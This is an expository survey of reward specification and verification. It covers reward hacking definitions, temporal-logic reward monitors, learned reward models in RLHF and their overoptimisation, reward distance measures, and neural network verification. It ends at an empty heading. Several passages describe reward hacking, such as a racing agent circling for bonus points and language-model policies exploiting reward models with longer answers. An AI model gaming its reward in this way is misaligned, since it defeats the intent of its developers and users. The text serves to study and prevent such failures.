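In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan consider a person with wrong beliefs about the environment. They describe the person's expectations as limits, such as "never", on how often a policy visits certain states, starting from the initial state. A reward that looks right to the person is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the real environment violates an expectation. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the person has mixed up the switches. The person chooses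 a reward that favours the switch they believe is safe, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no reward that is right in both the person's model and the real environment. Their switch example supports this only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe end state would lead to the right outcome in both models, because the engineer in this example cares about where the agent ends up. Rewarding actions solves the two-room problem, where the engineer cares about what the agent does.

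### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Engineers often train an agent on a *proxy*, a reward that only approximates the true one. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. In one racing game, an agent steered its boat in circles to collect bonus points instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a relation between two rewards. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

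J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If the two policies tie on either measure, they do not meet the definition. The definition is relative to a set of policies and an environment, including the environment's start distribution.

Their cleaning robot example shows that whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms the robot cleans: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy raises it by at least 1, while the most the robot can lose from the kitchen is 1, so the true reward can't fall. If the robot can also clean the attic with probability one half and leave the other rooms alone, the proxy becomes hackable,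 because switching to this policy from cleaning only the kitchen raises the proxy from 0 to ½ and lowers the true reward from 1 to ½.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies that choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is linear in how many times it takes each action in each state. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, a small change to some policy will raise one and lower the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change this result, because small changes in every direction remain possible. For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies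 differently by turning some strict preferences into ties or some ties into strict preferences.

The start distribution can also decide the matter. In the one-step example, let action 0 always earn 0. Action 1 truly earns 1 in either state, but the proxy gives it 1 in a and 3 in b. Both rewards rank 11 highest and 00 lowest, so among deterministic policies only the order of 10 and 01 is open:

| Runs that begin in a | True value of 10 and 01 | Proxy value of 10 and 01 | Hackable? |
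|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.8 | no |
| 60% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 1.2 | yes |
| 80% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | no |

An engineer who tested the proxy with 80% of runs starting in a would find no conflict between the two rewards on these policies. If that share later dropped to 60%, the proxy would rank the wrong policy higher, although neither reward had changed. If random policies are included, the proxy is hackable in all three rows. At 80%, for example, a policy that takes action 1 half of the time in a and never in b has a true value and a proxy value of 0.4. The proxy ranks 01 above it, although the true value of 01 is only 0.2.

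Skalse and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Brown and colleagues, under which a policy is aligned if its value is close to the best possible at every state. Neither definition implies the other, because a hackable proxy can still produce a policy that is nearly optimal at every state, and an unhackable proxy may give good and bad policies the same value.

Hackability is also a worst-case notion, since it requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes their definition too strict. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that any improvement in the proxy is safe, but it does not estimate how often hacking occurs.

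### Rewards built from temporal formulas

An engineer can derive the reward from a temporal formula instead of inventing numbers. A *reward monitor* is a small machine that reads the run and outputs a reward at each step. For "the agent reaches done after having asked", the monitor only has to store whether the agent has asked. The agent then learns on pairs of an environment state and a monitor state. The reward is Markov on these pairs, although it depends on the history of the original system.

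Many such monitors output 1 once the run satisfies the formula and 0 before that, so an agent with a long task may try many actions before it receives any reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, and the value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the values of φ and ψ. The monitor's registers store the largest value of φ so far for "eventually φ" and the smallest so far for "always φ".

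One test is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The label "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 as the tilt reaches 0.209 radians, so "always balanced" has a higher value for a slight wobble than for a near fall. Once the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor outputs a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run.

Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor outputs the value that the logic assigns to the formula. However, the policy with the highest total reward may not be the one that best satisfies the formula. Suppose the formula is "eventually finished" and an episode lasts 15 steps. One policy finishes half of the job at once and then stops, so it receives 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. Another receives nothing for ten steps, then finishes the whole job and receives 1 in each of the last five steps. The second policy fully satisfies the formula,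 but its total is only 5. A monitor that rewards only a finished job would give the second policy 5 and the first 0.

They also claim that a policy without memory is enough once the monitor is combined with the environment, but their definition of the combined states leaves out the monitor's registers. A cart that is upright now but nearly tipped over earlier gets a lower reward for "always balanced" than one that never wobbled. The reward is therefore Markov only if the combined state includes the registers, which record how close the cart came to tipping.

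In experiments on twelve standard environments, the quantitative monitor led to higher average task completion than the true-or-false version in eleven. In Frozen Lake, the quantitative monitor led to 59% and the true-or-false version to 62%, which doesn't fit the claim that the quantitative version always does at least as well. The environments' built-in rewards did better than the quantitative monitor in nine of the twelve. These averages cover all training episodes, so they reflect both how fast the agent learned and how well it behaved in the end.

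### Limits of the translation

Discounting can make a reward favour the wrong policy even if the reward follows directly from the formula. Suppose the agent must eventually reach done and can either guess or work carefully. If it guesses, it reaches done at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise deletes the files. If it works carefully, it never deletes anything and reaches done with probability q at each step. Careful work satisfies the specification with probability 1 for every positive q, so it is always the better policy.

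Let the agent earn 1 when it reaches done, with discount factor γ. The value of guessing is 0.9γ. The value V of careful work satisfies V = γ(q + (1 − q)V), which gives

V = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.99, guessing is worth 0.891. Careful work is worth 0.908 if q is 0.1. If q is 0.05, it is worth only 0.832, so the agent would learn to guess. Raising γ to 0.999 makes careful work worth more at q = 0.05, but guessing is still worth more at q = 0.005. For every discount factor below 1, there is some q at which the reward favours guessing. An engineer who knows q can choose a suitable γ, but reinforcement learning is mainly useful when nobody knows the transition probabilities.

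In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that certain translations from LTL to rewards are impossible if they must preserve the optimal policies without using the transition probabilities. They also prove that, for safety specifications, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of steps fixed in advance. For example, suppose one action never deletes the files and another deletes them with probability 1/N at each use. If the agent repeats its action forever, the first satisfies "never deleted" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. But the two will probably look the same in far fewer than N trials. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of trials is always enough to tell them apart.

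A later paper by Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*, avoids the first obstacle by replacing discounted reward with the average reward per step over an infinite run. If the agent in the example earns 1 at every step after it reaches done, careful work has a long-run average of 1 for every positive q, and guessing has 0.9. Le and colleagues prove that a translation of this kind exists for all LTL specifications if the reward can use a finite memory. An agent can then learn an optimal policy in the limit. This doesn't contradict the result about safety, because learning in the limit has no deadline.

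### Checking the reward before training

A complicated reward written by hand is a program and can contain errors. In *MoVEMo*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues therefore check the reward with a model checker before training begins. They wrote a reward for a simulated racing car as six automata with 21 states in total. Each automaton covers one aspect of driving, such as position on the road, speed or damage. Other automata supply the sensor readings, which can take any value at fixed steps within a chosen range.

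Mallozzi and colleagues checked, for example, that on a straight road the reward for speed is negative whenever the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed. In CTL, this property is an AG formula about the reward automata. They report that such checks helped them find and fix mistakes in the reward. A tool then translates the automata into a monitor that gives the agent its reward during training.

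This check covers combinations of sensor readings that a car may never produce, so it is close to a global check of the reward. But it proves nothing about the policy, because a reward can have the right sign in every state and still favour bad behaviour. For example, a car that loses 1 by leaving the road for one step still gains overall if it can then spend two extra steps in the centre, earning 1 for each.

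Without other cars on the track, the agent took an average of 2.1 hours to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 3.4 hours with an existing reward. With opponents, it also learned slightly faster, in 12.0 hours rather than 13.1, but it was stuck 37% of the time rather than 30%. The two rewards differ in content, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in results is due to the model checking.

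Another option is to remove the safety requirement from the reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes a tool that first searches a model of the traffic scene for all actions that avoid collisions and keep the car on the road. Reinforcement learning then chooses only among these actions. The result is safe in the model even if the reward is badly designed, and the reward only has to guide the car to its destination. If the search finds no safe plan, the engineer knows before training that no reward could produce one in that model. The search is exhaustive, however, and in Gu's earlier experiments the computing time grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

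## On which inputs must a learned reward model be right?

Nobody can write down a formula that measures how helpful an answer to any question is, so engineers who train language models often use people's judgements to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Even if some reward function expresses what people want, the learned one will differ from it on some inputs, and how much this matters depends on which inputs.

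### Accuracy on pairs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method. For each prompt, a person or an automatic judge compares two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, which stand for the probability

P(answer 1 is the better one) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability of the recorded choice is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

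Engineers test the reward model on pairs of answers that they held back from training. The model's *ranking accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Some benchmarks compare one good answer with three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

An accuracy of 90% is an average over the test data, like the risk averaged over a start distribution. It doesn't establish local satisfaction, because the model could be wrong about any particular prompt, or global satisfaction, because the model is wrong on one pair in ten. The average also depends on how often each kind of answer occurs in the test data. The policy trained on the reward will produce a different mix of answers, so the model's accuracy on them may differ.

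### A small error and a large loss

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one kind, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The model gives these answers a score of 1, but their true value is 0. The best other answer is worth 0.8.

The mean error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Ranking accuracy is also high, because the learned reward model can misrank only pairs with exactly one faulty answer, which make up about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives a faulty answer. It gets a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, which is 0.8 less than the best policy's true reward.

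The loss is smaller if the search for high scores is weak. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If 0.1% of the language model's answers are of the faulty kind, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is faulty is 1.6%, and with 1,000 answers it is 63%.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that limited training has a similar effect for a simplified kind of policy. If the learned and true rewards differ only on answers that are improbable at the start of training, training on either reward produces nearly the same policy for a while. For this to hold over longer training, these answers must start out rarer, with the permitted probability shrinking exponentially with training time.

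### When a low error guarantees a low loss

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call the lost true value *regret* and prove a positive and a negative result.

If every action in every state has positive probability in the data, then a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. To prove this for a single choice between answers, let d be the smallest probability of any answer in the data, and ε the mean error. The policy picks an answer whose learned reward is at least as high as that of the truly best answer. Its regret is therefore at most the error on the picked answer plus the error on the best one. Each has probability at least d, so the two errors add up to at most ε/d.

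If the faulty kind is the rarest answer in the example, d is 0.001 and the bound is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, not far above the actual loss of 0.8. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the mean error would have to be at most 0.0001. With a million equally likely answers, the mean error would have to be at most 0.0000001, and a language model can give far more answers than that.

For any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. A reward model can overrate every answer a bad policy gives and still have a mean error below ε, if those answers together make up less than a fraction ε of the data.

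Engineers usually try to prevent this by *regularisation*, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model before RLHF. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × exp(learned reward / β).

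Suppose the reference policy gives the faulty kind 0.1% of the time and otherwise gives answers worth 0.8 and 0.3 equally often. The best penalised policies are then:

| Penalty weight β | Faulty answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
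| 0.02 | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a rise and fall in language models in 2023 and called it overoptimisation.

In this example a weight of 0.1 works well, but an engineer who sees only the learned reward cannot know this. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist under regularisation. No weight is safe for every reward model, because a rarer answer can have a larger error without raising the average much. Suppose that β = 1 and that the faulty kind of answer has a probability of one in a million and a learned reward of 19.2. The mean error is only about 0.00002, but the best penalised policy gives such an answer about 99% of the time.

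### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, as it is in many benchmarks, one can compare the learned reward with it directly instead of testing on pairs. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number produces a large difference without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative differ only slightly but rank policies in opposite orders.

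*Potential shaping* doesn't affect the ranking either. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole discounted run, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the initial state, which no policy can influence. A useful distance should therefore ignore both scaling and shaping.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance of this kind, called EPIC. EPIC first removes the shaping from each reward by subtracting averages over randomly drawn states and actions, then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

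EPIC draws the two states of a transition independently, so it also uses the rewards for impossible transitions. In the six-state agent, only 7 of the 36 ordered pairs of states are possible transitions, but EPIC uses all 36 if it draws states uniformly, including a direct jump from idle to deleted. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, because they may become possible after deployment. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, and the error shows only if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

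They prove that if the distance is D, an optimal policy for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16 × K × (the size of the true reward) × D / (1 − γ).

K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. If the learned reward's policy always makes a transition that has a probability of 0.1% in the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000. If that probability is 0, the theorem gives no bound. A uniform distribution covers every transition, but the bound can then be very loose. For six states, two actions and γ = 0.9, K can be as high as 72, which makes the bound 11,520 times the product of the reward's size and D.

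Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD in 2022. It removes the shaping by averaging over successors that the environment allows, so it uses fewer impossible transitions. It can still use some, because one of its terms pairs a successor of one state with a successor of another. For the move from asking to done, this term can include the reward for going straight from working to idle. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret.

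STARC distances, by contrast, can be computed from possible transitions alone. One version takes a fixed policy, such as random actions, and replaces the reward for each action by its *advantage*, the amount by which taking that action first and then following the fixed policy beats following the fixed policy throughout. It then rescales both results and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For larger distances they prove bounds in both directions:

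- if the learned reward rates one policy at least as high as another, the true loss from switching to it is at most a constant times the distance;
- for some pair of policies, the true loss is at least another constant times the distance.

They measure the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no such bound, because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even where no policy can affect the outcome.

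The STARC guarantee covers one environment and one start distribution. Skalse and colleagues remove unreachable states before computing the distance, so for an agent that starts in the idle state, two rewards that differ only in the maintenance and deleted states have distance 0. EPIC with uniform coverage would give them a nonzero distance. STARC is thus close to the reachable-state reading, while EPIC is close to the global one.

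Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, although the exact distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimate. The estimates still ranked the four altered rewards in the expected order.

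### Settling every state with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test of exact alignment, meaning that the robot's policy has the best possible value at every state under the human's reward. The test is short because they assume that

- the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks actions that are optimal for some reward;
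- this reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, and the human's reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

Suppose the features are the number of jobs finished and the number of files deleted. The human's weights are +1 for each job and −4 for each deletion. In each of many states, the robot can either do nothing or finish some number n of jobs and delete one file. The human wants it to do nothing if n is at most 3 and to act if n is at least 5, and is indifferent if n is 4.

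Let the robot's weights be w₁ for jobs and w₂ for deletions. Two questions about its preferences are enough:

- Does it prefer doing nothing to three jobs and a deletion? If so, 3w₁ + w₂ < 0.
- Does it prefer five jobs and a deletion to doing nothing? If so, 5w₁ + w₂ > 0.

Together the two answers imply that w₁ is positive. The robot will therefore also refuse a deletion for one or two jobs and accept it for six or more, so it is aligned in all the states, however many there are. Both preferences must be strict, because a robot with weights of 0 is also rational but is indifferent between all actions and might delete the files for nothing.

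The general test works the same way. In each state, every pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action gives one inequality on the robot's weights, and many of these inequalities follow from others. Brown and colleagues prove that the human can run this test by asking for the robot's weights, rewards, values or preferences between runs.

Watching what the robot does provides much weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues show that action queries alone can't establish exact alignment, because a policy that chooses actions at random may have a small chance of taking a bad action that the tester hasn't seen yet. They also prove that a tester who can design the test environments needs only two to verify a rational robot's alignment across an infinite family of environments.

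They say that a weighted sum isn't a restrictive assumption, because the features can be arbitrarily complex. But the human and the robot must share the same features. If the robot's reward also depends on a third feature, such as whether a backup exists, the robot may answer both questions correctly and still delete files for a single job when that feature has a different value. It is hard to see how anyone could rule this out for a large neural network. The 0.1% example has the same structure, because the test leaves out the faulty kind of answer just as it leaves out the third feature here.

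### Ranking policies instead of answers

A reward model is meant to rank policies, so another option is to test it on policies whose order is known. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a way to do this without the true reward and without training a policy on the learned reward. The paper counts one policy as better than another only if its true value is higher at every possible starting state. This applies the initial-state reading to policies, and it leaves some pairs of policies unranked, because each may be better from a different starting state.

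Their data are pairs of runs from the same initial state. They assume that the preferred runs come from an optimal expert and the rejected runs from a single worse policy. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate from the preferred runs how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Repeatedly shift this policy towards actions with high estimates, and keep a sequence of policies from worst to best.
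4. Score runs of each policy with the reward model and compute the rank correlation between its order and the order of the sequence.

The final score, PPAC, is the average of these correlations over the initial states. It is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if they are reversed.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on five hand-made rewards for each of two tasks, one in which an agent must find a key and open a door and one in which a simulated two-legged robot must run:

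| Reward | Door task | Running task |
|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| true reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| constant (door) or random (running) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

An older measure that only compares pairs gave the first four rewards a perfect score on both tasks. STARC, which had access to the true reward, wrongly rated the shaped version as different from the original. This is consistent with the noise that Skalse and colleagues had found.

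The score of −0.94 is odd, since a constant reward contains no information about which policy is better. A likely reason is that runs in the door task end at the goal, so a constant positive reward favours slow policies. Wang and colleagues compare the scores only with the intended order of the five rewards, not with the quality of policies trained on them.

Their proof that each policy in the sequence is better than the last has a gap, because the estimates assume that the expert takes over. Suppose an agent chooses between an easy job, which always earns 0.9, and a hard one, which earns 1 if done well and 0 otherwise. The expert always does the hard job well, so the estimate is higher for the hard job. A poor policy that picks each job half of the time and does the hard one well 1% of the time earns 0.455 on average. After one moderate update, it picks the hard job 52.5% of the time but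 does it well only 2.7% of the time, so its average drops to 0.442. The high scores of the true rewards suggest that the policies were mostly in the right order in the two tasks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score certifies a reward model only on the inputs the runs cover. The reward model in the 0.1% example would get a perfect score if none of the policies in the sequence gave the faulty kind of answer.

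### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Reward models for language models are still usually judged by their ranking accuracy on a benchmark. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, appeared in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) said that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models, because it contains artefacts and leaves them little room to score higher.

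RewardBench 2, its successor, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Malik and colleagues tested how well these scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses.

For best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. For RLHF, they trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Here the benchmark helped only to identify poor reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good policies, provided they matched the training setup. Results dropped sharply if the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in RLHF.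 Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

The difference between the two uses is consistent with the 0.1% example. Choosing among 16 answers keeps the output close to what the language model already writes, whereas RLHF can make rare answers common.

Later work also suggests that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark scores, and the learned reward rose steadily during training with each. But one policy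 kept improving on independent tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, so they measured agreement with that model. They saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers.

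Several groups report that their own new benchmark predicts better. The paper on cultural awareness gives a figure of over 60% for its benchmark, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims a much higher correlation than other benchmarks. The benchmarks' designers made these comparisons themselves and chose the tasks on which they judged the policies.

Shang and colleagues argue that the correlations are weak because some errors do no harm and others help. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the policy's current average, training will usually make neither more common. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true reward first settled on that answer and stalled. When the mediocre answer was wrongly scored −1, the policy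 went straight to the best one. A version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors below the policy's average usually predicted the results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

### Whether scores survive rewording

A benchmark usually contains each answer in one wording, but a policy can produce it in many. If the reward model overrates one of a thousand wordings, training can make that wording the policy's default. A reward model should therefore give similar scores to all wordings of an answer that differ only in style.

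Current reward models often fail when inputs change in ways that shouldn't affect their judgment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes them as sensitive to changes in style, domain and format. Malik and colleagues refer to their "surprising brittleness" and cite ReWordBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that alters inputs without changing which answer is better. Wu and colleagues found that even small changes can lower accuracy substantially, sometimes below chance. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a model still recognises the better answer when length, formatting and style favour the worse one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses it alongside RewardBench 2.

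Policies do exploit such weaknesses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes in RLHF. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and the policy did better on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. The paper also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better chat result, and that how easily the policy could exploit the reward model in this way mattered more.

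## What can be proved about a neural network at one input and at all inputs?

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is measured only on the answers in that benchmark. A *neural network verifier* is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in some region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. Researchers mostly use verifiers on classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. They most often check for robustness, meaning that a small change to the input doesn't change the assigned class.

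### Robustness around one input

A classifier is *locally robust* at an input x, for a distance ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of x the same class as x.

For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change to any single number in the picture. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up or down by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, the region around one picture contains up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. "Local" here therefore refers to a whole region of inputs, unlike in local satisfaction, which concerns a single designated state.

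We can connect the two meanings by treating each input as a state and adding a transition from every input to every input within distance ε. A classifier is then locally robust at a picture it classifies as a cat exactly when that picture satisfies "AX cat". This definition doesn't require the picture to show a cat, so a classifier can be robust at a picture it misclassifies. Benchmarks therefore usually also require the correct class.

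### Robustness at every input

The obvious global version requires local robustness at every input. A classifier that labels numbers as negative or positive, with the threshold at 0, fails this requirement even though it makes no mistakes. If ε is 0.02, the inputs −0.01 and 0.01 are within ε of each other but get different labels. A smaller ε doesn't help, because −ε/2 and ε/2 are always a counterexample.

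This happens to any classifier with a decision boundary. If the classifier were robust at every input, no small step from one input to a nearby one could change its label. Every such transition would preserve the label "cat", like an inductive invariant. But a long enough series of small steps leads from any picture to any other, so the classifier would have to label every picture "cat". Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that only a degenerate network, which gives all inputs the same label, can be robust at every input.

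One earlier repair adds an extra class for inputs where the two most probable classes are nearly tied, and relaxes the requirement there. Another divides the inputs by their categorical features, such as a yes/no answer on a form, and compares only inputs in the same part. This second repair works only if the classifier gives every input in a part the same class, so it doesn't suit classifiers whose decisions depend on continuous quantities.

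Their own definition uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A network is globally robust for a confidence threshold κ if, whenever its confidence at an input x is above κ, it predicts the same class for x and every input within distance ε of x.

Suppose the classifier of numbers gives "positive" the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−100x)). Its confidence at −0.01 and 0.01 is 73%, so this pair is not a counterexample when κ is above 0.73. The classifier still fails with κ = 0.85, because it is 86% confident at 0.018 and gives the other label to −0.002. It passes with κ = 0.89, because it reaches that confidence only at inputs more than 0.02 from the threshold, where every neighbour has the same label as the input.

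The claim covers fewer inputs as the threshold rises. A network that is never more than 89% confident would pass with κ = 0.89 whatever it did, so such a proof is informative only if the network often exceeds the threshold.

### How a verifier works

Most verified networks consist of *ReLU* neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

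Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, which output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The network adds the two, so its output is the absolute value of x. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can proceed as follows:

1. *Look for a counterexample.* It tries some inputs and moves towards those with higher outputs. The highest output is 1, so it finds none.
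2. *Bound each layer.* Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the question.
3. *Split into cases.* If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases meet the specification, so the proof is complete.

If the limit were 0.5, the first step would soon find a counterexample such as x = 0.8.

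The bound of 2 was too high because it treated the neurons as independent, although they can't both output 1 for the same x. Better verifiers use bounds that depend on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the specification without splitting.

In larger networks even these bounds are often too loose, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Each neuron may be on or off, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. An algorithm can in principle check them all, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no verifier can be fast on every network.

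Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode *3-SAT*, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", holds. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) then outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Some input makes all these neurons output 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

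### Comparing two runs

A verifier checking local robustness is given x and its class, so it only has to search for x′. For global robustness, it has to search for both inputs. Global robustness is a property of pairs of runs, like the task "take the same action in both states", which no reward function could express. Logicians call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*.

Athavale and colleagues reduce a specification about pairs of inputs to an ordinary property by joining two copies of the network into one. The joint network takes a pair (x, x′) as a single input, and the specification is a condition on that input. Joining the copies doubles the number of neurons, so for a network of 50 neurons, the number of possible on/off patterns rises from 2⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰.

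Confidence creates a second difficulty. The *softmax* function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, contains exponentials, but the verifier, Marabou, works with straight lines. The method therefore approximates one part of softmax with 35 line segments, with a proven limit on the total error. That limit is 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten, which makes the ten-class guarantee nearly useless, so the method suits yes/no decisions.

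The tests used four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on public data about loans, incomes, law students and criminal defendants. The loan network was robust above 75% confidence, even for large input distances, but had counterexamples below 70%.

The same method can check fairness by comparing inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute and are otherwise nearly the same. For the loan network, the verifier proved that neither gender nor age changes a decision made with more than 50% confidence. The network was right in only 71% of cases, though, so this proof doesn't mean its decisions are good. For the network that predicts reoffending, the verifier took 26 seconds to find two inputs that differed in ethnicity and got different predictions, even with a confidence threshold of 99%. With a threshold of 99.9%, it proved that no such pair exists, which took nearly three hours.

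### How far verifiers scale

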